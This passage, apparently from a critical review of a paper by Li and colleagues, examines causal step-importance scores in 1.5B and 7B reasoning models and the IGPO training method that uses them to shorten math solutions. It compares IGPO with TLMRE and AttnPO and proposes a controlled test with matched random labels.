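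In the second test, Li and colleagues checked whether suppressing a step changes the model's answer. They took one high-scoring and one low-scoring step from each of 100 solutions. For each step, they compared four completions from the altered model with four from the original, and subtracted the rate at which the original model's answers differ by chance. Suppressing high-scoring steps changed the answer much more often than suppressing low-scoring ones, in both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. Some of this difference follows from the definition of the score, since a step scores highly when suppressing it changes the answer's probability. Still, the test shows that the changes are large enough to affect what the model writes.

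Suppressing a high-scoring step might also damage the model more than suppressing a low-scoring one. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the altered models 25 unrelated problems that the original had solved in all four attempts. Accuracy was similar whether high-scoring or low-scoring steps had been suppressed, which is evidence against widespread damage. But these problems are probably easy for the model, so a small loss of ability might not show. The check also can't detect damage limited to the original problem, such as a generally lower probability of writing "20".

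### Training with the scores

Altering the model for every step would be too slow during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues therefore scored the steps of 1,000 correct solutions per model, labeled the top 40% as important, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the labels from the text. The training method, IGPO, uses only these predictions, so the causal measurement affects training only as far as the predictor reproduces it. The predictor may have learned what important steps usually look like, including their wording.

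IGPO rewards correct answers but reduces the reward for longer ones, so a long correct solution can have a negative training advantage if the others in its group are shorter. In correct solutions, IGPO multiplies positive advantages by 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, for steps that the predictor rates as unimportant. It sets negative advantages to zero for important steps. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks. TLMRE, an earlier method, uses the same kind of length penalty but doesn't select steps, and AttnPO selects steps by attention mass.

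| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| TLMRE | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| AttnPO | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| IGPO | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

IGPO reduced the larger model's average length by 62%. TLMRE reduced it by 35% without selecting steps, so a good part of the reduction doesn't require any measure of importance. For the smaller model, IGPO reduced length by 57% and TLMRE by 48%. IGPO was the most accurate for both models, but it led TLMRE by only 0.7 and 0.2 points.

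Even the extra shortening may not depend on choosing the right steps. IGPO weakens positive updates on unimportant steps but leaves negative ones at full strength, so for most steps the length penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward for being correct. Random labels would have a similar effect, much as random selection did in the SAS experiments.

Li and colleagues replaced their labels with ones based on simply perturbing the text, while keeping the share of important steps the same. Accuracy was similar, but the solutions were longer, and the combined efficiency score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. This suggests the choice of labels matters somewhat. But both sets of labels come from interventions, so the comparison can't show how much either adds to a selection made without intervention.

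To measure the benefit of causal selection alone, one could train the same model several times with IGPO's reward and multipliers, changing only which steps are labeled important. The first set of labels would come from interventional credit. The second would label the same number of steps at random, matching them for length, position and mean log-probability. The third would choose steps by log-probability alone. The total size of the updates would also need to be about the same for each set, because removing surprising steps weakens the update more than removing predictable ones. If interventional credit still produced shorter or more accurate solutions than the matched random labels, something other than the steps' predictability would have to explain the difference.
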